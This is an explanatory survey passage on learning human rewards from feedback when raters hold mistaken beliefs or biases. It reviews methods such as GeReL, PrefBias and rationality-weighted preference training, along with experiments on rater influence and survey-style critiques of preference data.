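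In the covered-route example, let s be the points that the rater gives for shelter, and p the chance of damage that she expects on an open route in the rain. The covered route takes 3 minutes longer, and damage would cost 50 minutes, so in the rain she values the covered route more highly by

s + 50p − 3

Her choices imply that this difference is 7, so s + 50p = 10. This could mean a bonus of 10 and no fear of damage, no bonus and an expected risk of 20%, or many combinations of the two. In sunshine she expects no damage and prefers the open route by 3 points, so s must be 0 and p must be 0.2. Since she places no bonus on the other route, a robot that knows it is waterproof can take the open route in any weather.

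The calculation works because the program assumes that she values shelter equally in rain and sun. With rainy-day choices alone, the answer would depend on what the program assumed about s and p beforehand.

### Learning beliefs from a known goal

The problem is easier if the agent already knows the person's goal. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred what people believed about their controls by watching them perform tasks with known goals.

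Their program assumes that a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return she expects from the action, given her beliefs. It then adjusts the believed dynamics and the Q values together so that the Q values predict the recorded actions, and it penalises any Q value that doesn't follow from the known reward and the believed dynamics.

A single task isn't enough for an agent to infer a person's mistaken beliefs. If a player always heads for the same target, the agent can explain everything she does by supposing that she expects every button to take her straight there. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain different actions, which rules out that explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some action could produce. In simulations on a grid with 49 possible targets, the inferred beliefs became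 more accurate as the number of targets grew. The restriction helped when the simulated user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from square to square.

In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia. The program correctly inferred that the user thought the arrow keys set the point's speed, when they actually set its acceleration.

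Reddy and colleagues then used inferred beliefs to infer unknown goals. After learning a simulated user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, the program recovered accurate rewards from the user's misguided actions on new tasks. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the beliefs too difficult to learn.

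Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. They crashed often and flew as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The program worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then carried out the action that would come closest to that result. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

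The assistance worked, which is indirect evidence that the program had identified the players' beliefs. But it also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to compare this assistance with assistance based on deliberately wrong beliefs.

### Ratings that depend on expectations

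Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, dropped the requirement that the agent know the goal. Their method, GeReL (short for generalized reward learning), uses ratings of a robot's behaviour. It assumes that the rater first works out what the robot should do, given her goal and her beliefs, and then rates the robot by how closely it does this. If π̃(a|s) is the probability with which she expects action a in state s, the predicted rating of an n-step run is

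highest rating × (π̃(a₁|s₁) × … × π̃(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose the highest rating is 10 and the robot takes three actions, each of which the rater expected with 90% probability. The formula predicts a rating of 9. If she expected the third action with only 10% probability, the prediction falls to 4.3. Actual ratings vary randomly around the prediction.

This formula actually measures explicability, and it can underrate good behaviour. If two moves are equally good, the rater expects each of them half the time, so the formula predicts a rating of 5 for a run of such moves even though the robot couldn't have done better. Such ties are common on a grid, where a robot can often approach a corner by going either up or across.

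GeReL needs a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards and believed dynamics, before it uses any ratings. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, and the prior for the weights is a bell curve whose spread the designer fixes. The believed dynamics have a separate set of probabilities for each combination of state and action. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally of imaginary past trips. Nine dry trips and one damaging trip represent a 10% risk of damage, while ninety dry trips and ten damaging ones represent the same risk with more confidence.

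Bayes' rule would in theory give the probability of every combination of reward and beliefs after the ratings, but the exact calculation is intractable. GeReL uses *variational inference*, which replaces the exact answer with the closest distribution from a simpler family. The program draws candidate rewards and beliefs, works out what a rater with each combination would expect, and predicts her ratings. It then shifts its distributions towards the candidates that predicted the real ratings well. In symbols, it maximises

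E[log p(ratings | w, Θ)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − KL(q(Θ) ‖ p(Θ))

where w stands for the reward weights, Θ for the beliefs, p(w) and p(Θ) for the priors, and q for the program's current distributions. The first term rewards accurate predictions and the other two penalise departures from the priors.

The simpler family treats reward and beliefs as independent, but when the evidence comes only from rainy days, a higher value for shelter implies less fear of damage. Two independent distributions can't represent that trade-off, so the program is likely to settle near one combination and be too confident in it.

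### A rater who thinks up is down

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one setting, the simulated rater believed that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. A rater who wants the robot to reach the top will approve when it chooses "down". A program that assumes she understands the commands will infer that she wants the robot at the bottom. In the other setting, the rater's idea of the controls was rotated, so she expected "up" to move the robot left, for example.

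The comparison included a version of GeReL and a standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations, both of which assumed that the rater's beliefs were correct. It also included an adapted version of SERD, an earlier method that estimates rewards and dynamics together. The errors below are distances from the true values.

| Method | Reward error, reversed controls | Belief error, reversed controls | Reward error, rotated controls | Belief error, rotated controls |
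|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| SERD, adapted | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs held correct | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard method, beliefs held correct | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

With reversed controls, inferring the person's beliefs more than halved the reward error, from 26.72 to 12.17. The rewards estimated by methods that assumed correct beliefs moved in the opposite direction from the true rewards. But the distance between reward functions reveals little about behaviour, as Skalse and Abate objected in another context. Gong and Zhang report that GeReL recovered the right pattern of high and low rewards, but they do not report how much reward a robot would earn by acting on it.

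The simulated rater also made the task easier than a real one would. Its ratings came from a reward and a false belief of the kind GeReL infers, and the false belief never changed. A person who thought that "up" moved the robot down would presumably notice her mistake after watching the robot move a few times.

### Coffee in the rain

The second test involved people. A robot had to fetch coffee from a café, and in the rain it could either get wet or use an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, because Gong and Zhang expected the robot's appearance to influence people's beliefs about its abilities. They had set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill.

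They recruited 20 people for each group and kept 12 in each, after excluding those who failed a check or answered in under three minutes. Before rating any behaviour, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale:

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

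So people expected more spills from the humanoid, contrary to the true dynamics, and they also cared more about keeping it dry. They then rated eight demonstrations according to Gong's dissertation, or seven according to the 2020 paper. From these ratings, GeReL inferred both differences between the groups. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the *wheeled* robot dry.

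An example with invented numbers shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a spill loses 10 points. One person values keeping the humanoid dry at 4 points but expects a 30% risk of spilling, so she values its umbrella at 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1 point. Another values keeping the wheeled robot dry at 3 points and expects a 10% risk, so she values its umbrella at 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2 points. If the true risks are 10% for the humanoid and 20% for the wheeled robot, a program that assumes both people know them will add back expected losses of 1 and 2 points. It will infer that keeping the robots dry is worth 2 and 4 points, when the correct values are 4 and 3.

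The reversal is between the two groups, and doesn't mean the program inferred that people wanted the humanoid to get wet. The evidence is also thin, with 12 people in each group. A common correction for asking two questions lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and neither result would pass. Gong and Zhang show the inferred weights in a chart but report no statistical test of the difference between the groups. The only independent measure of what people wanted was their answer to the second question, so the study can check whether GeReL got the order of the two groups right, but not whether it inferred any person's priorities correctly.

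### From ratings to comparisons

GeReL keeps a separate set of probabilities for every state and action, which is impractical for a robot that moves continuously. In the third chapter of his dissertation, Gong extended the approach to such robots and replaced ratings with comparisons. His method, PrefBias, uses one neural network for the reward and another for what the rater believes about the dynamics. Both networks are Bayesian, so each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value.

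PrefBias changes the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying exp(total reward) for each clip by the probability that the rater would assign to the events in it:

score of a clip = P(start) × ∏ₜ P_believed(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ))

If both clips start from equally likely states, comparing their scores gives

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + log P_believed(A) − log P_believed(B))

so a clip loses points for showing events that the rater considers unlikely. This isn't quite what the campus rater does. If she thinks the robot has an 80% chance of getting through the rain undamaged, a clip in which it arrives safely loses only −log 0.8, or about 0.2 points. Her fear of damage was worth 10 points. To explain it, PrefBias would have to infer that she gave the robot about one chance in 22,000 of arriving safely. The formula describes someone who marks down implausible clips, whereas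 the campus rater marks down *risky decisions*, even when they turn out well.

PrefBias can choose which clips to show by looking for pairs on which the rater's inferred beliefs and the robot's own model predict the most different preferences. In the covered-route example, it would favor rainy-day comparisons, where her beliefs matter most, over the sunny-day ones that reveal her goal. The technique improved results only slightly, perhaps because, as Gong suggests, the selected comparisons revealed a lot about beliefs but too little about the reward.

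### Five simulated tasks

Gong compared PrefBias with PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons and assumes the rater's beliefs are correct. As a benchmark for good performance, he also trained an "oracle", an agent that received the true reward directly. All the raters were simulated.

| Task | True dynamics | Rater's belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with two corridors | Robot handles ice but may get stuck in sand | Ice makes the robot unpredictable; sand may only slow it | PrefBias matched the oracle; PEBBLE learned to use the sand |
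| Navigation past a pit | Robot can safely drive near the pit | Robot may fall in if it gets close | PrefBias matched the oracle; PEBBLE took a detour |
| Lunar Lander | An invisible wind blows from left to right | There is no wind | Neither method matched the oracle |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Movement is slightly random | Movement is reliable | PEBBLE stayed near a return of zero; PrefBias did much better but varied widely |
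| Cheetah, a running robot | Movement is slightly random | Movement is reliable | PrefBias came closer to the oracle than PEBBLE |

In the first task, PEBBLE briefly performed as well as the oracle and then got worse. It had found the icy route while exploring, but the reward it learned from the rater later led it to avoid that route. PrefBias needed 800 comparisons to match the oracle in the navigation tasks, and it took longer to train because it fits two models.

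Gong concludes that the method reaches near-oracle performance, which fits the two navigation tasks but not Lunar Lander. He plots learning curves but doesn't list the final returns, so the size of the remaining gaps is hard to judge.

The experiments also lack a run in which PEBBLE learns from a rater with correct beliefs, so its shortfall could come partly from the ordinary difficulty of learning from comparisons. Its failure on Hopper is especially hard to interpret, because the rater was wrong only about a small amount of randomness. The scoring formula is one possible explanation. If a simulated rater uses it to score clips and believes that movement is almost perfectly reliable, a step that lands three standard deviations from where she expected lowers the clip's score by 4.5 points. Small wobbles could then influence her choices more than the robot's speed does.

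### How much the prior decides

In PrefBias, the robot first learns a model of its own dynamics from experience, then centres its prior for the rater's beliefs on that model. In a navigation test, Gong compared this prior with one centred on random values. The random prior led to worse estimates of both the beliefs and the reward, and to lower returns.

Centring the prior on the truth is reasonable if people are mostly right. When the data can't settle the matter, though, the program's answer depends on how far it allows beliefs to stray. Suppose it has only the campus rater's rainy-day choices. Its prior puts the shelter bonus at 0, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and centres the believed risk on the true value, also 0. The most probable explanation then depends on the standard deviation of the believed risk:

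| Standard deviation of the believed risk | Inferred shelter bonus | Inferred believed risk | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 8 | 4% | Covered |
| 10 percentage points | 5 | 10% | Covered |
| 20 percentage points | 2 | 16% | Open |

All three explanations fit her choices equally well. In the first two rows, the robot still takes the covered route in sunshine, which is the mistake the method was supposed to prevent. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that reward and belief are not fully identifiable even when the program has a correct model of how people turn them into ratings, and that their priors help select an answer.

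To give a program a better prior, Gong proposes using crowdsourcing to learn which misconceptions are common in a given situation. If most people on campus think that water damages robots, the program can start by assuming that a rater there thinks so too. Building on the work of Reddy and colleagues, an engineer could also tell the rater that only speed matters and ask her to compare routes in the rain. Because the goal is known, her answers would reveal how much damage she expects. Shah and colleagues got modestly better results when their program learned from some tasks with known rewards.

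The inferred beliefs don't have to be perfect. In the simulations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, the change in a person's behaviour predicted the error in the inferred reward better than the size of the false belief did. If someone overestimates a danger on a road she would never choose, a program can miss her mistake and still infer her goal just as accurately.

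The robot's model also has to be right. Suppose the service door really does jam in humid weather, but the robot has used it only on dry days. A rater is then right to avoid the door, but the robot will attribute her caution to a false belief and may get stuck. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a limit on the reward error for agents that must estimate a hidden state. One part of the limit shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and another is proportional to the error in the agent's estimate.

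### What people do when the ground is slippery

GeReL and PrefBias both assume that beliefs about the dynamics shape people's feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students. Participants planned routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable and the edges safe, and the others read that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the holes. Nobody saw the elf move, so experience couldn't change their beliefs.

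Each participant gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points to correct a route, and placing obstacles to make the elf plan again. The researchers measured how closely the resulting routes resembled the best ones for slippery ground. They estimated that telling participants the ground was safe shifted their feedback by about one standard deviation towards routes suited to stable ground. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections probably wouldn't avoid the problem.

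Participants also rated how likely the elf was to slip. Changes in this rating accounted for a little over half of the shift when the pictures showed grass, and about a third when they showed ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that one question couldn't capture, or people may have chosen the routes they thought the instructions recommended. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the beliefs, so these shares are less certain than the overall shift.

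This trial is much stronger evidence than the coffee study that beliefs change feedback when the goal stays the same. But the experimenters gave participants their beliefs, so the trial can't show how often people misunderstand real robots. It also didn't test a remedy. A direct test of GeReL or PrefBias would assign people goals and false beliefs, then check whether the program could recover the goals from their feedback.

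Such a program would also have to handle people who learn. Gong assumes that a rater's beliefs don't easily change as she watches the robot, and Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs stay fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating a person's policy as constant, and studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. A rater who sees the campus robot get through ten storms undamaged may stop preferring the covered route, and a program that assumes fixed beliefs could mistake this for a change in what she wants.

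These methods don't transfer directly to language models, because standard preference training has no dynamics for the rater to be wrong about. Her mistakes are about facts, or about what will happen when a user follows the advice. Suppose a rater believes that antibiotics cure colds and therefore prefers an answer that recommends them. A program with reliable medical knowledge could infer that she wants the user to recover, and train the model to give different advice. The program would need a model of her medical beliefs and, in place of the true dynamics, a trusted account of the facts. Where experts disagree, the developer would have to decide whose account to use.

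## Can biased feedback be discounted or prevented?

GeReL and PrefBias need a detailed model of what the rater believes, and few developers have one. Developers without one can still give less weight to feedback that looks unreliable, or collect feedback in a way that produces fewer errors.

### How much should one choice count?

The simplest way to give feedback less weight is to lower the rationality parameter β, which many engineers leave at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β does far more harm than underestimating it.

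Suppose a program considers only two possibilities for the campus robot, that the open route is 3 points better than the covered one or 3 points worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen route by exp(3β). A careless rater who really prefers the open route picks it in two comparisons and the covered route in three. A careful rater picks the open route all five times. If the program starts with no opinion, it ends up with these levels of confidence:

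| Assumed β | Careless rater: confidence that the covered route is better | Careful rater: confidence that the open route is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With β = 3, one extra vote makes the program assign the wrong answer a probability close to 1. With β = 0.3, the program still favors the wrong answer, but a few more comparisons could reverse that, and it still learns the right answer from the careful rater.

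Ghosal and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If a person never makes a mistake, her true reward function is among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the program assumes. If she does make a mistake, its probability under her true reward function falls exponentially as β rises, so the program favors other reward functions under which the mistake would be a good choice. Developers who can't estimate β should therefore guess too low rather than too high, though the program will then need more comparisons to reach the same confidence.

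To estimate β, the researchers gave people a known goal and observed how well their feedback served it. For example, if a rater knows that only minutes count and chooses the route that is 3 minutes faster in 82% of comparisons, her β is log(0.82/0.18)/3, or about 0.5. The researchers need to know the goal because they can infer only the product of β and the difference in reward from ordinary choices.

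For the same reason, a neural network can cancel out any single β by rescaling its rewards. Fitting β matters more when the program can't rescale so freely, as in these experiments, where it chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions. It also matters when the program combines several kinds of feedback that differ in reliability.

### What a single β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β could help with systematic errors. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. They then inferred each person's goal from demonstrations, once with β set to 1 and once with a fitted β.

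Fitting β improved the results for the first two biases but not for optimism. Even where it helped, a program that knew the exact bias often did much better.

A low β can approximate short-sightedness because someone who looks only one step ahead sees little difference between most moves, and so seems to choose almost at random. The best-fitting β for short-sighted people was also about the same for every goal, so a value estimated on practice goals still worked on new ones. For optimists, the best-fitting β changed from goal to goal. When either bias was extreme, all the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well, so no value of β could have identified the right one.

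A positive β can shrink a difference in reward but never reverse it, so it is a poor way to model a false belief. Suppose an engineer tells the campus rater that only speed matters, and collects half her comparisons in rain and half in sunshine. The open route is 3 points better in both. In sunshine she picks it 95% of the time, but in rain she fears damage and picks it about once in a thousand comparisons. Overall she picks the better route 48% of the time. Because that is less than half, the best nonnegative β is 0, and the program would ignore all her feedback, including her reliable choices in sunshine.

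### A weight for each comparison

A separate β for each comparison would let the program keep the sunny-day choices and discount the others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set these values with the help of a second language model, which acts as a judge. It looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison then gets the weight

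β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around that point. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a choice with D = 0.3 had a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 had a weight of 0.05.

One of the biases affects judgments about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Since D refers to the chosen answer, a rater with statistical training who answers correctly keeps almost full weight, even though most people get the question wrong.

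The weights have to differ by enough to outvote the biased labels. Suppose that four raters compare the same two answers, and that three choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one. Let x be the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the biased one, and let β_b and β_s be the weights of the biased and sound labels. The training loss is

L(x) = 3 log(1 + exp(β_b x)) + log(1 + exp(−β_s x))

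At x = 0, the slope of this loss is (3β_b − β_s)/2. The loss is convex, so its minimum lies at a positive x only if the slope at zero is negative, which requires

β_s > 3β_b

The sound label therefore needs more than three times the weight of each biased label, or more than five times if there are five biased labels.

A fixed β cannot meet this condition because it gives every label the same weight. The biased answer wins by (log 3)/β, and changing β only changes the margin. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the sound label counts about 20 times as much as each biased one, and the sound answer wins by about 2.6 points.

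The judge's estimates also need to fall in the right range. If it gave the sound choice a D of 0.05 and the biased choice a D of 0.20, both weights would be above 0.99 and the three biased labels would outweigh the sound one. The weighting fails in the same way if D depends only on the question, since all four labels then get the same weight. Horter and colleagues tried this on a smaller dataset, and the trained model chose the sound answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β.

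### Results with three and five biased labels

The main dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the least biased option with the most biased one. They then created the labels themselves, usually three for the biased answer and one for the sound answer. They trained a reward model on the weighted labels and used it to train a language model, which then chose between the two answers to 2,900 new questions. It picked the sound answer this often:

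| Biased labels for each sound one | Fixed β of 1 | Separate β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model picked the sound answer 42.4% of the time. At three to one, fixing β at other values or setting it randomly worked about as badly as fixing it at 1. The weighting didn't noticeably reduce the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

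Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. At five to one, the weighting therefore prevented a collapse but left the model close to guessing. The same is true of BRU, the smaller dataset, where the weighted model scored 49.2% and the models with fixed β scored 9–10%. BRU has 205 questions, and only 21 of them were in the test.

The CogBias average also combines very good and very poor results. On the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. On the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, close to chance, accuracy rose by at most 1 point.

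Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's estimates until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. At 83% accuracy, the helpful differences in weight on pairs the judge got right were on average 1.84 times as large as the harmful ones on pairs it got wrong. At 57%, they were still 1.12 times as large. They conclude that the method tolerates a poor judge, but they didn't train models with these noisier weights. A small average advantage also doesn't guarantee that the sound label gets more than three times the weight on any particular pair.

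### Who decides which answer is sound?

The judge needed labelled data to reach its accuracy on CogBias. For some biases it consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts. They used more labelled data to choose k and θ. A developer applying the correction to a new comparison would also have to know which bias to look for, and ordinary preference data don't include that information.

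Horter and colleagues acknowledge that language models also pick up human cognitive biases from their training, so a model used as a judge may miss a bias that it shares with the rater. They expect judges to be better at recognising biases than at avoiding them, because training data contain many descriptions of biases. That fits the results for most of the 29 biases, but not for the four that the judge could hardly detect.

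A more basic problem is how the labels were constructed. At three to one, every question had labels for both answers, always in that ratio. After weighting, the label that counted was usually the one for the answer the judge found less biased, so the judge effectively chose the preferred answer. A model trained directly on the judge's choices, without any human labels, might have done just as well, but the experiments didn't test this.

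Real comparisons often have only one label. If that label is biased, a low β makes it count for less, but it still slightly favours the biased answer. The reward model can learn to prefer the sound answer only from other questions where somebody chose well. One test suggests that such learning can carry over to new questions, though the gain was small. It used 100 CogBias questions about anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. A model trained on BRU chose the sound answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

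### Teaching raters to choose by a rule

A developer can try to get raters to choose in the way her program assumes, instead of repairing their labels afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game with which Knox and colleagues had compared total reward with regret. They tried to get some raters to choose the clip with the higher total reward and others to choose the clip with the lower regret.

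In the first experiment, the screen displayed the relevant figure for each clip. This isn't possible in practice, because a program that could calculate the figure would already know the reward function. In the second, people learned to calculate the figure themselves and practised with feedback. Others had the same training but then judged clips from a different game, set in space. In the last experiment, only the question changed. In place of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often people's choices agreed with the intended rule:

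| Intervention | Intended rule | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
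| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures or training people clearly worked within the same game. Training people to use regret had no effect in the new game, perhaps because it tired them. They found it harder to concentrate than people trained on the total-reward rule, and they felt less able to calculate regret. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people already chose by regret 73% of the time.

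A change of wording can have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. By one measure, the wording significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests treat each choice as independent evidence, but each person made around 50 choices, so the results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their p-values suggest.

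Better agreement with a rule also didn't guarantee a better learned reward. Data from people who had learned to choose by regret in the original game led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's data. People who had learned to choose by total reward agreed with that rule much more often than the control group did, but their data led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to the difficulty of identifying a unique reward function from comparisons of total reward.

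### Feedback as a survey

Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question influences the answer. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that preference training is partly a survey, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine their answers, and partly content moderation, because those answers determine what a model may produce. Raters receive instructions on what counts as good behaviour before they start, and developers often remove disagreements or reduce them to a single label.

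D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards. A survey should define the population whose opinions it claims to measure, for example, but the people paid to label answers may differ from a model's users in ways that affect their preferences. A survey should also have construct validity, meaning that its questions measure what they are supposed to. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose values their models reflect. Their analysis covers only what companies publish, and a company may follow better procedures than it describes.

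Construct validity fails if raters understand "helpful" in different ways. A developer could check for this by asking a few raters to explain their choices, and then replace the word with separate questions, such as how informative and how comforting an answer is.

A developer can also let raters say they have no opinion, which considerably changes the distribution of answers in ordinary surveys. Repeating a small share of the comparisons would help identify people who answer without a stable view. Screening out such people in advance would be hard, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings.

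Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that a more flexible noise model could replace this work, because different problems need different remedies. A developer can discard an answer from someone who has no opinion, but she needs to rewrite a question that people misunderstood. Lowering β would give both kinds of answer less weight without fixing the question.

### Correcting a judgement or replacing it

A developer who tells raters that the campus robot is waterproof corrects a factual mistake but still lets them decide how much speed matters. The suggestion that developers describe an agent's limitations before asking for preferences works the same way.

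People trained to choose by total reward in the delivery game then had to say which path had the highest "score so far", which meant adding up points rather than saying which path they liked. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was always better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People trained to use regret averaged 6.3. The first group often followed a rule they didn't accept, so their labels are a poor record of what they thought.

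The researchers aimed to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. They could be fairly confident of doing so in the delivery game, because they had told everyone what each outcome was worth. But if raters were judging replies to a grieving user, telling them to value practical advice more than comfort would decide the question they are supposed to answer.

Developers may have good reasons to give such instructions. A company can decide, for example, that its model must not help people make weapons, whatever raters prefer. But it shouldn't then describe the resulting labels as evidence of what people want, since they mainly record how well the raters followed its policy.

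Lowering the weight of a choice raises the same issue, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They defend their method by saying that it applies only to biases psychologists have long studied. The Linda question is an easy case because probability theory settles the answer regardless of anyone's preferences. Sunk costs, another bias in their data, are harder. Someone who finishes a dull course because she has already paid for it may be reasoning badly, or she may care about finishing what she starts. A judge that always treats her choice as a bias would discount a real preference in the second case.

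A developer can check for a mistake by explaining the correction to the rater and asking whether she wants to change her answer. Most people who learn that the robot is waterproof would probably choose the faster route. If a rater understands the explanation and keeps her original choice, the developer has much less reason to call it a mistake.

### Choosing between kinds of feedback

A developer can also choose a kind of feedback in which the likely biases do less damage. Comparisons, for example, cancel out a rater's general harshness and can avoid the distortions that arise when people turn a judgement into a number.

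Suppose cautious driving always produces a trip of quality 6 out of 10, while bold driving produces a 10 half the time and a 3 the other half. Bold driving is better on average, by 6.5 to 6. But a rater who gives five stars to a 10, four to a 6 and two to a 3 will give cautious driving an average of 4 stars and bold driving 3.5, so her ratings favour the wrong one. If her choices between trips follow their true quality, comparisons will show that good bold trips beat cautious ones by 4 points and bad ones lose by 3, which correctly puts bold driving ahead by half a point on average.

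Comparisons lose this advantage when the bias affects how good something seems to the rater. A rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy will score a confident answer higher and choose it more often. Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected one a higher rating. In such cases, a developer can't assume that the choice is right and the rating wrong.

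In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people made few mistakes, and less informative when they made many. A careless demonstrator can do many things that reveal little about her goal, but in a comparison she chooses between two options, which the program can pick so that either choice is informative.

They also tested seven people on a task where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating a separate β for each kind of feedback improved the results from demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could then ask for comparisons instead of relying on poor demonstrations.

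### What a biased source can add

Developers often have a lot of cheap feedback and a little good feedback. Suppose the true difference in reward between two answers is 1, and 100 experts with no shared bias compare them. Their estimate of the difference will typically be off by about 0.23. An estimate from a crowd of 10,000 people has almost no random error, but it has a bias of about 0.5 in an unknown direction.

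If the developer simply pools all the comparisons, the crowd makes up 99% of the data and the typical error is about 0.5. The best weight for the crowd's estimate is the experts' squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors:

0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 17%

With this weight, the typical error is about 0.21, slightly lower than with the expert comparisons alone. Adding the 10,000 biased comparisons reduces the error about as much as adding 20 more expert comparisons would, and using a million biased comparisons would reduce it no further.

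Averaging several crowds can reduce bias if their biases are unrelated. The average of four such crowds would typically have a bias of 0.25, half that of a single crowd. If all four work under the same instructions and share the same bias, averaging does not reduce it.

If the remaining error in the learned reward is at most ε for every answer, the agent may choose an answer up to 2ε worse than the best one, because the reward can be ε too low for the best answer and ε too high for the chosen one. If a shared bias causes the error, this loss can recur on every decision until the developer finds a source of feedback without that bias.

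## How should an agent weigh its own optimum against what people expect?

An agent that has learned exactly what people want can still surprise them. Suppose the campus robot has learned that its owners care only about speed. It knows that it is waterproof and that the open route is 3 minutes faster than the covered one. A groundskeeper who didn't help train it expects it to stay under cover in the rain. The robot can take the open route and surprise her, take the covered route and arrive 3 minutes later, or explain that rain doesn't harm it.

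### What a surprise can cost

A self-driving car with excellent sensors may do best to change lanes in a few sharp, precisely calculated moves. A passenger who assumes it drives no better than she does may think this reckless. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give this example and warn that such surprises can add to people's mental workload and reduce productivity, safety and trust.

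Gong describes a factory robot that fetches parts for a worker. If she underestimates how well it handles delicate, valuable parts, she may fetch one herself when the robot would have been quicker, or try to stop the robot halfway. If it carries on regardless, she may trust it less.

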